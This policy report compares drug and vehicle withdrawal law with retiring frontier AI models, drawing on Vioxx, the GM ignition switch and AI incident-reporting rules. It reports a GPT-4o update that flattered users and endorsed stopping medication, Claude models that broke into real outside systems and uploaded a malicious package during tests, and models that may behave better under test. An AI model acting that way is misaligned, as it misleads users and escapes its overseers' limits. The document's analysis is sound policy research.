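# Drug and product withdrawal standards as templates for retiring AI models

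## How drugs, vehicles and AI models enter and leave the market

A product withdrawal ends the supply of something that was lawfully on the market. US authorities have had the power to remove medicines from sale for more than a century and have acted against dangerous cars since the 1960s. They have developed rules on who must show harm and what happens to units people already own. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, reached hundreds of millions of users before any comparable rules existed.

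How to retire such a model became a practical question in June 2026, when a US government order took two of the AI company Anthropic's models offline. Proposals to cap the computing power that developers may use in training raise the same question, because people may already depend on models above the cap when it takes effect.

### Approval before sale, or certification by the maker

In the United States, a company may not sell a new prescription drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2018), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes the process. After laboratory and animal tests, the company applies to test the drug on people, and the FDA has 30 days to object. Phase I trials examine dosing and acute side effects in a small number of volunteers. Phases II and III test whether the drug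 works in larger groups of people who have the disease, while researchers continue to watch for harm. The company then files everything in one application. FDA staff assess whether the drug is safe and effective for its proposed use and whether its benefits outweigh its risks, and they also check the labeling and manufacturing. The FDA generally expects two well-controlled Phase III trials but allows some flexibility. An approval covers a defined group of patients under stated conditions, and the FDA continues to oversee the drug for as long as it is on sale.

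Unlike drugs, new cars do not need government approval before they are sold. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets performance standards for brakes, tires, seat belts and much else. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may sell a new vehicle unless it meets the standards in force and carries the manufacturer's certification, which Canis (2021), in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, describes as a label that the manufacturer fixes to the driver's door jamb. NHTSA later checks compliance by buying a sample of new cars from dealers and having independent laboratories test them. The program dates back to 1968, according to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* (2013), a statement by the agency's compliance office. When a car appears to fail, the manufacturer may examine it and question the laboratory's staff before the agency decides whether to go further.

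A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so the law also covers "safety-related defects". NHTSA's booklet *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* defines these as problems that pose an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. A sticking accelerator qualifies, but a broken air conditioner or an engine that burns too much oil does not. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, since they must report the safety defects they find and fix them free of charge. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall. The manufacturer can challenge the order in federal court, where the agency bears the burden of proof.

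These two ways into the market give withdrawal two different meanings. With a drug, there is a permission to take back. The FDA once judged that the benefits outweighed the risks for some group of patients, and later evidence can undo that judgment even if every pill is exactly what its label promises. With a car there is no permission to revoke, so the agency has to find something wrong with the vehicle. Doubt therefore falls on different parties, at least at the start: a new drug of unknown safety stays off the market, while a new car of unknown safety is already on the road. (The exact legal tests for removal are a further matter, and they don't follow from the entry rules alone.)

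The drug regime also has a gap, because revoking an approval stops future sales but doesn't recover drugs already sold. In a statement reported by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the consumer group Public Citizen backed a House bill to widen the FDA's recall powers. It pointed out that the agency could order recalls of medical devices and of biologic products such as vaccines, but not of prescription or over-the-counter drugs. The FDA asks companies to recall those drugs, and they usually comply. NHTSA is in nearly the reverse position, since it can't refuse a car entry to the market but has strong power over cars already sold. A legislature writing rules for AI could likewise grant power over which models enter the market without granting power over models already in use, or the reverse.

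### Four words for taking a product away

Regulators use the following terms inconsistently, so this report gives each one a fixed meaning. *Withdrawal* means ending the supply of a product, by the maker's choice or by order. *Recall* means retrieving, disabling or repairing units already in users' hands. *Suspension* means halting supply temporarily during an investigation, and *reinstatement* means bringing back a withdrawn or suspended product, usually on conditions. Withdrawal and recall can happen separately. A drug company may stop shipping a medicine but let patients finish the packs they have, while a carmaker may recall cars to repair a faulty part and keep selling the model.

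The FDA uses different categories. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a recall is a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers unlawful and against which it would take legal action, such as seizure. In FDA guidance, a "market withdrawal" is a firm's removal or correction of a product over a minor violation that would not lead to legal action, or over no violation, as when it rotates old stock. This is much less serious than what a newspaper means when it reports that a company has withdrawn a drug.

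Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines withdrawal and recall in ways closer to their plain meanings. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to stop an AI system in the supply chain from "being made available on the market". Recall is any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, or that aims at "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system that deployers already have. Deployers are the people and bodies that use a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. Supplying a system in the course of a commercial activity counts as making it available on the market even if it is free, which matters because companies often give AI away.

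Both definitions apply to AI *systems*, which the Act distinguishes from models. A general-purpose AI model is a component that other firms can build into many products. A system takes an input and returns an answer, a recommendation or a decision. Article 3 has a definition that covers placing a model on the market, but none for withdrawing or recalling one. It is therefore unclear what recalling a model would involve when other companies have built it into thousands of systems, some of which may be harmless. The definitions establish only what the terms cover, not what powers exist over models.

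### How a frontier model reaches its users

Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers supply models in two main ways.

With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on computers that it or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests through an app, or through a programming interface that lets other firms' software do the same. They receive only the answers, never a copy of the model. Withdrawal and recall are therefore the same act, since every user loses the model when the servers stop responding. Suspension and reinstatement are equally simple. This makes a hosted model far easier to take away than a drug or a car, provided that the weights have not left those computers and every partner that hosts them cooperates.

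The other way is to release an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. People can run it on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on. The developer can stop supplying the model by deleting the download page, but existing copies remain, and they are the main obstacle to any recall.

A model's *safeguards* are the measures that block or limit dangerous use. A developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs with classifiers (smaller programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden), or watch accounts for suspicious patterns. A *jailbreak* is a way of getting the model to do what these measures should prevent. When a hosted model has a weak safeguard, the developer can often change the classifier without changing the weights, much as a carmaker replaces a part. With an open-weight model, whoever runs it decides which safeguards to keep.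 A judgment that a model is safe therefore usually applies to the model together with a particular set of safeguards, and either can change after release.

### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

Proposals for an AI agency modeled on the FDA date back to at least 2017, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), and became prominent in 2023. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would set up an agency to license AI efforts above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke those licenses. Most of the debate since then has been about controlling entry to the market, with much less about revoking licenses.

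Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, give the most careful account of whether FDA-style approval fits AI. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. The power to refuse approval gives the regulator influence over how firms run their tests, and the results give it grounds for refusing. Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, so a company with drugs in development has reason to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge them. This presumably helps with withdrawal too, because a firm that fights the FDA over an aging medicine will have its next one reviewed by the same people.

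All this depends on conditions that the drug industry meets, and Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets them. A drug is the same molecule for every patient, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of people who took it. But developers and customers can fine-tune an AI model (train it further on new material) or embed it in "scaffolding", software that connects it to tools and other programs, and each change can alter the risk. An order to withdraw a model therefore has to specify when a modified model counts as a new one, and whether evidence against one version counts against related versions.

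Carpenter and Ezell also doubt how much anyone can know about AI's harms. Liver damage is a familiar danger of medicines, with established measurements and statistics, and trials are large enough to detect many such effects. For AI, regulators may be able to list the possible harms but not estimate their probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, or they may not even be able to list them. Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its failures, is limited because people test for what they have already imagined. The financial stress tests before 2008 had the same weakness and did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better under test than in use. Still, Carpenter and Ezell think a horrific imagined outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

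Two more weak points concern how harm spreads and who builds the models. The harm from a bad medicine falls mostly on those who take it, but Carpenter and Ezell think the risks from AI models could be highly contagious. A jurisdiction with lax rules would then endanger its neighbors, so common rules would matter more than they do for drugs. Drug sponsors are also few enough to watch, and doctors and insurers help watch them. With AI, many small organizations might come to build or modify capable models, and the firms that deploy a model often know less about it than its developer does. But rising training costs favor a handful of large companies, so production could become concentrated instead, and the owners of big data centers might notice unreported training runs.

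They rank two of these obstacles highest: enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the mismatch between AI evaluation and a regime built on large samples and well-defined risks. They think the mismatch is perhaps the most important obstacle of all. They stress that neither shows that approval regulation is impossible for AI.

Much of this concerns market entry. Withdrawal looks somewhat easier because, by the time anyone wants to remove a model, it has a name, usually a known supplier, and a record of use. But defining the product is still a problem, and the uncertainty remains. It could be worse after release if the harm happens only once.

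Carpenter and Ezell would chiefly keep drug regulation's link between testing and the power to refuse approval, and would let it develop through experience with lighter rules such as registration and incident reporting. They also note that a drug approval is reversible in practice, because the regulator can remove the product later. The history supports a gradual approach. The 1906 drug law let the US government inspect and remove products already on sale, but the government gained a veto over new medicines only in the 1930s and began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. But the same history gives reason to expect less of what happens after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies and five years later had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. They also admit that if the most severe risks materialize while regulators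 are learning by trial, recovery may be difficult.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, is more willing to borrow from FDA regulation in *Safe before sale* (2023). It interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It found the models at least as complex as the devices, more novel, and potentially as dangerous. It mainly recommends requiring approval before the models themselves enter the market, with the burden of proof on developers. It also concedes that high compliance costs could entrench large companies, that the FDA assesses products for narrow uses, and that regulators may rely too heavily on industry expertise.

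One of its proposals is that the law should compel developers, deployers and hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to restrict, suspend or retire a model if harmful impacts, misuse or security vulnerabilities arise. Including hosts makes sense because the host of an open-weight model controls the download page. But the proposal sets no minimum level of harm and does not require comparing harms with benefits, even though people have misused every popular model. The same rule applied to drugs would leave few medicines on the market. The proposal needs a threshold, and the drug and vehicle regimes are an obvious place to look for one.

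The AI Now Institute, a US research group that convened its own panel of experts, disagrees about where to apply FDA methods. It thinks they work best for particular applications, where someone can check whether a product does what its maker claims. A base model has no fixed list of uses to test against, so the institute suggests looking instead to financial regulation and how it handles system-wide risk. The choice affects withdrawal because removing one application leaves the model available for every other purpose, including dangerous ones, while removing the model disables all the applications that depend on it.

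The institute draws two lessons that fit either layer: companies should bear the burden of proof, and regulators should judge effectiveness together with safety, because nobody can say whether harms outweigh benefits without evidence of the benefits. It also argues that the FDA's power peaks before a drug enters the market and drops significantly afterwards, both in what the agency can do and in what it has done. If so, a withdrawal standard modelled on the FDA's would copy the agency where it is weakest. This weakness would matter more for AI than for drugs, because in 2024 the institute found no comparable approval stage at which US regulators could stop an AI company. With no approval to revoke, the closer parallel is the carmaker, whose products stay on the market until someone proves a fault. The claim about the FDA can be tested against the record of actual withdrawals.

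A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, imposed reporting duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The institute observed that this threshold was just above the largest model then running, so the duties applied to no existing system. A compute cap set at the same level would not have raised the question of retiring existing models, but a lower cap would have done so immediately.

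*You can't recall AI like a defective drug*, an early 2026 Fast Company article by the business writer Faisal Hoque, rejects the analogy outright. It argues that drug regulation works because few firms can afford to enter the market (a new drug costs $1.1 billion on average), the product is physical, and development is slow. Capable AI models can cost a fraction of that amount. Copying their weights costs almost nothing, and the weights can't be recalled once they are out.

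The point about copies is hard to dispute for open-weight models, but it doesn't hold as stated for hosted ones, since the developer can cut off every user at once. Hoque responds by pointing to distillation, in which one model is trained on another's output. Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese AI companies had used 24,000 accounts to draw more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude for this purpose. A distilled model is still a different product, with its own supplier and perhaps only part of the original's ability, so it resembles a competitor's imitation more than a recalled drug left on the shelf. That distinction matters less, though, if the danger lies in what the model can do.

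Hoque notes that Anthropic shipped two major Claude releases within ten weeks, faster than any drug-style review could finish. That speed is an argument against requiring approval, but it affects withdrawal differently. Users of a withdrawn model might have a replacement within a couple of months, which would make withdrawal less disruptive than it is for a medicine with no substitute. However, the replacement may well have the same dangerous capability, and an order against one named model would then soon be out of date.

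## Detecting harm after release

The first evidence that a released product is doing harm is usually a *safety signal*, which is information suggesting that the product may cause a previously unknown harm or a larger one than anyone thought. A signal is only a reason to investigate further, and many turn out to be coincidence. Drug regulators find signals in reports from doctors, patients and companies, in databases of medical records, and in trials that run after approval.

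### Reports of side effects

US drug companies must tell the FDA about every serious and unexpected adverse event within 15 days of learning of it. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA received 1.2 million new reports in 2016. The Service calls this surveillance passive because the agency learns of an event only when someone reports it. Some reported events have nothing to do with the drug, and many real side effects go unreported because nobody recognizes them. The reports also don't show how many people took the drug.

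Without a count of users, analysts can't calculate how often a drug causes harm, so they compare the reports with one another. The simplest measure is the *proportional reporting ratio*. Take an invented example:

| | Liver failure | Other events | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New drug | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 198,000 | 200,000 |

Liver failure makes up 4% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of the reports about all other drugs, so the ratio is 4. Under a common rule of thumb, this is a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and the chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts differ from what chance would produce) is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 89, so the drug would get a closer look.

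However, the ratio measures reporting rather than risk. If a newspaper story prompts doctors to send in another 40 old cases of liver failure, the ratio rises to 7.7 even though the drug is no more dangerous. The original ratio would be 4 whether the first 40 cases came from 10,000 patients (a risk of 1 in 250) or 10 million (a risk of 1 in 250,000).

The method works best for events that are otherwise rare and that doctors readily blame on medicines. It works badly for a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis, which doctors can easily explain without suspecting a drug.

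### Medical records and trials

In 2008 the FDA began building Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and electronic health records so that the agency doesn't have to wait for reports. By 2015 it had 19 partner organizations with data on 178 million people. The records include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so analysts can count a drug's users and compare them with another drug's. But doctors choose who gets which drug, so the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. The Congressional Research Service cites some researchers who saw little measurable impact from Sentinel for the money, and others who thought the work was hard but worth continuing.

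Databases also need time to accumulate enough users to reveal a harm. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* tests this on UK patient records for the painkiller rofecoxib, which the US company Merck sold as Vioxx. Over the whole period, current users had 18% more major cardiovascular events than past users. When the researchers repeated the analysis year by year, the increase became statistically significant only after three years on the market. The estimate was about as high after two years (48%, against 46% after three), but there were too few users to rule out chance.

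Randomized trials deal with the comparison problem because chance decides who gets the drug, but they can be too small to detect rare harms. If each patient has a probability *p* of suffering a harm, the chance that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the *rule of three*. So if no cases occur in a trial of 3,000 people, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

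Merck's application for Vioxx included data on about 5,000 patients, which an FDA official called quite a large database at a 2004 hearing (Senate Finance Committee, *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005). Even if all 5,000 had taken the drug and none had suffered a particular harm, that harm could still have occurred in 3 of every 5,000 users. At that rate, 12,000 of the 20 million people who reportedly went on to take Vioxx would have been harmed.

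Trials after approval can be larger and longer, and the FDA can require some of them, but their participants are often healthier than the people who will take the drug. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* points out that rofecoxib's trials largely left out patients with heart disease. In 2000, 68.8% of Western Australians aged 65 and over who had prescriptions for arthritis drugs also had prescriptions for cardiovascular drugs.

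### Vioxx and the naproxen explanation

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2, and blocking COX-1 can cause stomach ulcers and bleeding. Vioxx blocked mainly COX-2. From the start, there was a theoretical concern that blocking COX-2 alone might upset the balance between substances that promote blood clots and those that prevent them. According to a passage a senator read at the hearing, the FDA acknowledged this concern when it approved the drug and said that settling it would require a larger database.

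That larger body of data came from VIGOR, a Merck trial in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 milligrams of Vioxx a day, twice the usual dose, and half took naproxen. There was no placebo group, because Merck thought it unethical to leave people in pain for months. Preliminary results in March 2000 showed that Vioxx had more than halved serious stomach and bowel events, as Merck had hoped. But 20 patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

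The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that November left out three of the 20 cases. The journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of its authors had known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The omission reduced the relative risk from 5 to 4.25 and supported a misleading conclusion that the risk differed between patients with a medical reason to take aspirin and everyone else.

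A trial that compares two drugs can't show by itself whether one is harmful or the other protective. Merck chose the second explanation, that naproxen might have prevented heart attacks because it makes blood platelets less sticky, as aspirin does. Merck also checked two trials that compared Vioxx with placebo in patients with Alzheimer's disease or memory impairment. Its chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, told senators that cardiovascular events had been no more common on Vioxx than on placebo.

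To explain VIGOR's results, taken at face value, naproxen would have had to prevent 16 of 20 heart attacks, or 80%. Gurkipal Singh, a Stanford physician, told the committee that aspirin prevents only about 20% to 35%. In Merck's defense, 24 heart attacks are few, and the true relative risk could have been as low as 1.7. Modest protection from naproxen plus bad luck was therefore a possible explanation, but it was risky to rely on while millions of people were taking Merck's drug.

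The Alzheimer's trials were also less reassuring than they seemed. Documents from later litigation showed that in an internal analysis in April 2001, Merck had counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients on Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 on placebo. That July, it sent the FDA figures of 29 and 17, based on a different counting method. These were deaths from all causes, so they didn't prove that Vioxx damaged the heart, but they were still worrying.

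The FDA had VIGOR's results in June 2000 and took them to its outside advisers in February 2001. The label didn't change until April 2002, and the new text was a precaution, not a formal warning. David Graham, a scientist in the agency's drug safety office, said in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

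### The placebo trial that ended sales

APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps from returning, finally settled the matter. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) report that they randomly assigned 2,586 patients to take 25 milligrams of Vioxx or a placebo daily for three years. An outside committee that didn't know who was taking which reviewed each suspected blood-clot event, such as a heart attack or stroke. Forty-six patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had confirmed events, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11), or about one extra event for every 140 patients treated for a year.

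The trial's safety board alerted Merck on September 23, 2004, and Merck announced a voluntary worldwide withdrawal on September 30. Gilmartin said the company could probably have kept selling Vioxx with a new label, but that patients had alternatives.

Merck stressed that the extra risk had appeared only after 18 months of use, and the first published results showed similar rates up to then. This mattered because most people take painkillers for much shorter periods. But the trial's final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment, where possible. It put the relative risk at 1.79 and found no substantial change over time. The data were compatible with an increase that began early.

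Jüni and colleagues concluded in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier. They pooled 18 randomized trials in the order in which their data became available. By the end of 2000 there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, and the relative risk was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). The analysis has a weak point, though, because 24 of those heart attacks came from VIGOR. In the placebo-controlled trials the relative risk was close to 1, although with so few events the difference between comparison groups could easily have been chance. Someone who believed in 2000 that naproxen's protective effect explained the VIGOR result could still have believed it after seeing this analysis. A better argument against that explanation came from observational studies, which suggested that naproxen cut heart attacks by only about 14%.

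A later analysis by Ross and colleagues avoided the problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. At the end of 2000, the rate of cardiovascular events or deaths was about twice as high on Vioxx as on placebo, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant by June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Outsiders couldn't have done this calculation at the time because six of the trials were unpublished and came to light only through litigation, according to the medical news site MDedge. Those six trials included 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe.

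So by 2001 the signal was probably strong enough to act on, for anyone who pooled all the data. Merck had all of it, and the FDA had much of it.

### How many people Vioxx harmed

Graham's first estimate used the records of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, where high-dose Vioxx carried 3.7 times the risk of the rival drug Celebrex, and lower doses carried 1.5 times the risk. From 92.8 million prescriptions, he estimated 27,785 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003, according to PNHP's *FDA Memo Indicates Vioxx Might Have Contributed to About 27K Heart Attacks* (2004). He told the Senate that this estimate was extremely conservative. When he used the risks from VIGOR and APPROVe instead, he estimated 88,000 to 139,000 cases, and thought 30% to 40% of these people had probably died.

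Gilmartin called such figures "just speculation" and offered none of his own. He was right that nobody can tell which heart attacks Vioxx caused, and the totals depend heavily on who was taking the drug. Jüni and colleagues' relative risk implies one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients as healthy as those in the trials, but one for every 70 Vioxx users in Tennessee's Medicaid program, whose underlying risk was eight times higher. An estimate can therefore be far off even when the relative risk is correct. Still, all of Graham's figures are in the tens of thousands of people, and even the lowest would have justified a much faster response.

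### The ignition switch that General Motors and NHTSA missed

Merck and the FDA saw signs of harm from Vioxx but explained them away. In the General Motors case, company staff and the regulator each had part of the evidence but didn't combine it.

In cars such as the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, a weak ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position when a heavy key ring or a driver's knee pulled on it. The engine then cut out and the airbags stopped working. GM began its recall in February 2014, more than a decade after an engineer approved the switch even though it fell short of GM's own specification. The company eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars. It at first linked 13 deaths to the fault, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124.

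GM had received complaints about stalling since the cars went on sale. But its engineers treated stalling as an inconvenience because drivers could still steer and brake, according to the inquiry GM commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas in 2014. Other staff were investigating crashes in which airbags had failed to open, and for years didn't see that the two problems had the same cause.

In 2007, the head of NHTSA's defect-screening division proposed investigating the airbags, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 field reports. A review panel declined because the numbers didn't stand out enough from those for similar cars. By then, a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash had connected the switch to the airbags, and NHTSA had a copy.

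GM also made its model years harder to compare when the engineer approved a stronger switch in 2006 but kept the old part number. Airbag failures dropped off in later model years, and GM's investigators couldn't work out why, because the records showed no change to the part. An engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt discovered the change in 2013 by comparing old and new switches.

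### Who has to report harm from AI models

AI law has begun to require incident reports, but with a much higher threshold than the FDA's. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to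 provoke it.

Members of the public can also report such incidents. But a law like this will produce few reports, and drug safety methods depend on having many. A chatbot that contributed to suicides one at a time, in different places, would apparently never trigger the duty to report.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that an AI system has "directly or indirectly" led to. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. This reporting depends on the provider recognizing that its system led to the harm. FDA rules largely avoid that problem by requiring companies to report serious and unexpected events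 whether or not the drug caused them.

Apart from these duties, the sources of evidence are developers' own usage logs, tests by outsiders, and complaints. Outside tests can miss rare failures. By the rule of three, if 3,000 test conversations go well, the true failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that holds 100 million conversations a day would fail 100,000 times a day. This calculation generously assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. Testers are more likely to find failures if they search for them deliberately, but they then learn only that a failure is possible, not how often it happens.

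### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 25, 2025. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and they posted examples of it praising absurd business plans or endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, finishing about a day later.

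The rollback was complete four days after full release, far faster than the withdrawal of Vioxx or the recall of the Cobalt. This was most likely because the fault was visible in ordinary conversation, hundreds of millions of people were using the product, and the old version was ready to go back into service.

The company nevertheless had evidence before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, a randomized trial in which some users get the new version and a comparison group keeps the old one, and the users who got the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. None of the tests that decided whether a model could ship checked for sycophancy, and user approval is a poor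 measure of harm when the harm consists of telling people what they want to hear.

OpenAI also kept the name GPT-4o for the update, just as GM had kept the old part number for its new switch. Anyone outside OpenAI collecting complaints about "GPT-4o" would have been mixing reports about at least two different products.

### Break-ins during security tests

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings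 were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar case, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google had too.

This evidence is useful, but its strength is hard to judge because nobody outside the companies knows how many such tests they ran. Four break-ins in 50 tests with a live connection would suggest a much greater risk than four in 50,000. Models are also hard to compare, because a company that searches its records more carefully will find more incidents, which makes its models appear more dangerous. Drug regulators have the same problem, since a newly approved drug under close watch tends to collect more reports than an old one.

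On a plain reading, SB 53 didn't require a report of the incidents, because they caused no known deaths or injuries and Anthropic found no deception. The EU's definition might cover them if the damage to property was serious enough, though some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research excludes such testing. Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from the developers' own disclosures, but UK government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model.

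### Denominators, comparisons and independent reports

The developer of a hosted model is in principle better placed to detect harm than any drug company or the FDA. It can count every conversation, and it can randomly assign users to different versions and get results within days. But only the developer has this information, and it decides which outcomes to measure.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Unlike almost all other public information about AI harm, this figure has a denominator, but without a comparison group it can't be used to tell how the model affected these users. Some may have turned to the chatbot because they were already in despair, and it may have made some of them better and others worse. Measuring its effect would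 require comparing similar people who used different models, or none, and following what happened to them afterwards. Much of that happens in hospitals and homes, and OpenAI's logs don't record it.

Regulators could fairly easily ask for part of this. A developer could report how many people used each version of a model, give every version its own identifier, and share the results of its A/B tests on agreed measures of harm. Linking usage to health records, as Sentinel does for drugs, would be much harder because chat logs are among the most private records people create.

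Outsiders also have little data for counting harms. The public AI Incident Database relies heavily on news stories, so its counts partly reflect what journalists find interesting. Open-weight models are even harder to monitor because no one has a log of all their use. Detecting harm from them depends on outside tests and on whatever victims and investigators happen to report.

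## What a regulator must prove before ordering a withdrawal

A safety signal is enough to open an investigation, but a regulator must meet a legal test to force a product off the market. The tests for drugs, vehicles and other consumer products differ in what the regulator must show and in who loses when the evidence stays unclear. Evidence about the dangers of AI models is usually unclear, because much of it comes from tests rather than injuries.

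### Grounds for withdrawing a drug

Section 505(e) of the U.S. Congress's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), as later amended, lists the findings that oblige the US health secretary to withdraw a drug's approval. (The secretary leaves most of this work to the FDA.) One concerns patent paperwork. The others are:

- Clinical experience, tests or other scientific data show that the drug is unsafe under the conditions of use in its approved application.
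- New evidence, together with the evidence available at approval, shows that the drug is "not shown to be safe" under those conditions.
- New information, again together with the old, leaves a lack of substantial evidence that the drug does what its label promises.
- The application contains an untrue statement of a material fact.

Any one of these is enough, and the last two don't require proof of harm. The secretary also *may* withdraw an approval if the company fails to keep required records or make required reports, if its factories can't guarantee the drug's quality, or if it leaves a misleading label uncorrected. The FDA's regulation, 21 CFR 314.150, adds similar grounds, such as leaving a study of the drug out of the application without explaining why. A regulator can often prove such lapses from documents, which is far easier than proving that a drug causes heart attacks.

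The secretary can suspend an approval immediately on finding an imminent hazard to public health, and give the company a hearing afterwards.

A regulator may have to prove little to withdraw a drug on grounds of effectiveness. In 1962, Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness, even for drugs that already had approval. As the Fourth Circuit's *Usv Pharm. Corp. v. Richardson* (1972) explains, the secretary had to withdraw those approvals if the company, after notice and the chance of a hearing, failed to file substantial evidence of effectiveness. The FDA therefore didn't need to show that USV's products, which contained the plant compound citrus bioflavonoid, were useless. USV offered no adequate trials to support its claims, and the FDA's commissioner withdrew the approvals, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, which heard a later stage of the dispute in 1973.

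### Why the burden stays with the maker

Whether a drug is withdrawn can depend on whether the regulator must show that it is unsafe or only that it is no longer shown to be safe. Suppose a new trial finds 50% more strokes among patients on a drug, with a 95% confidence interval that runs from 10% fewer to 150% more. The trial doesn't prove either that the drug causes strokes or that it doesn't. If the FDA had to show that the drug was unsafe, the drug would probably stay on sale. Under the other standard, the company has to resolve the doubt or lose its approval.

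The FDA's *Enrofloxacin for Poultry; Notice of Hearing* (2002) explains how the burden of proof shifts from the regulator to the manufacturer. It concerns Baytril, Bayer's antibiotic for chickens and turkeys, which was regulated under an animal drug law with almost the same wording as section 505(e). The FDA's veterinary center first had to give a reasonable basis for "serious questions" about the drug's safety, using evidence that could be "merely suggestive of an adverse effect". Bayer then had the ultimate burden of showing that Baytril was safe.

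The center argued that Baytril bred resistant strains of *Campylobacter*, a bacterium that causes food poisoning, and that people caught them from poultry. Resistant infections in people had increased after the FDA approved such drugs for poultry. A risk assessment used a model to estimate that 9,261 people were affected in 1999, counting only those whose doctors had prescribed an antibiotic of the same class. The center inferred that these patients were likely to have had longer illnesses or complications. This evidence was still enough to require Bayer to prove that Baytril was safe. In March 2004 an administrative judge found that Baytril had not been shown to be safe, according to the Federal Register (2005), and the FDA withdrew the approval the following year. The case is a useful precedent for AI because the people at risk weren't the product's users.

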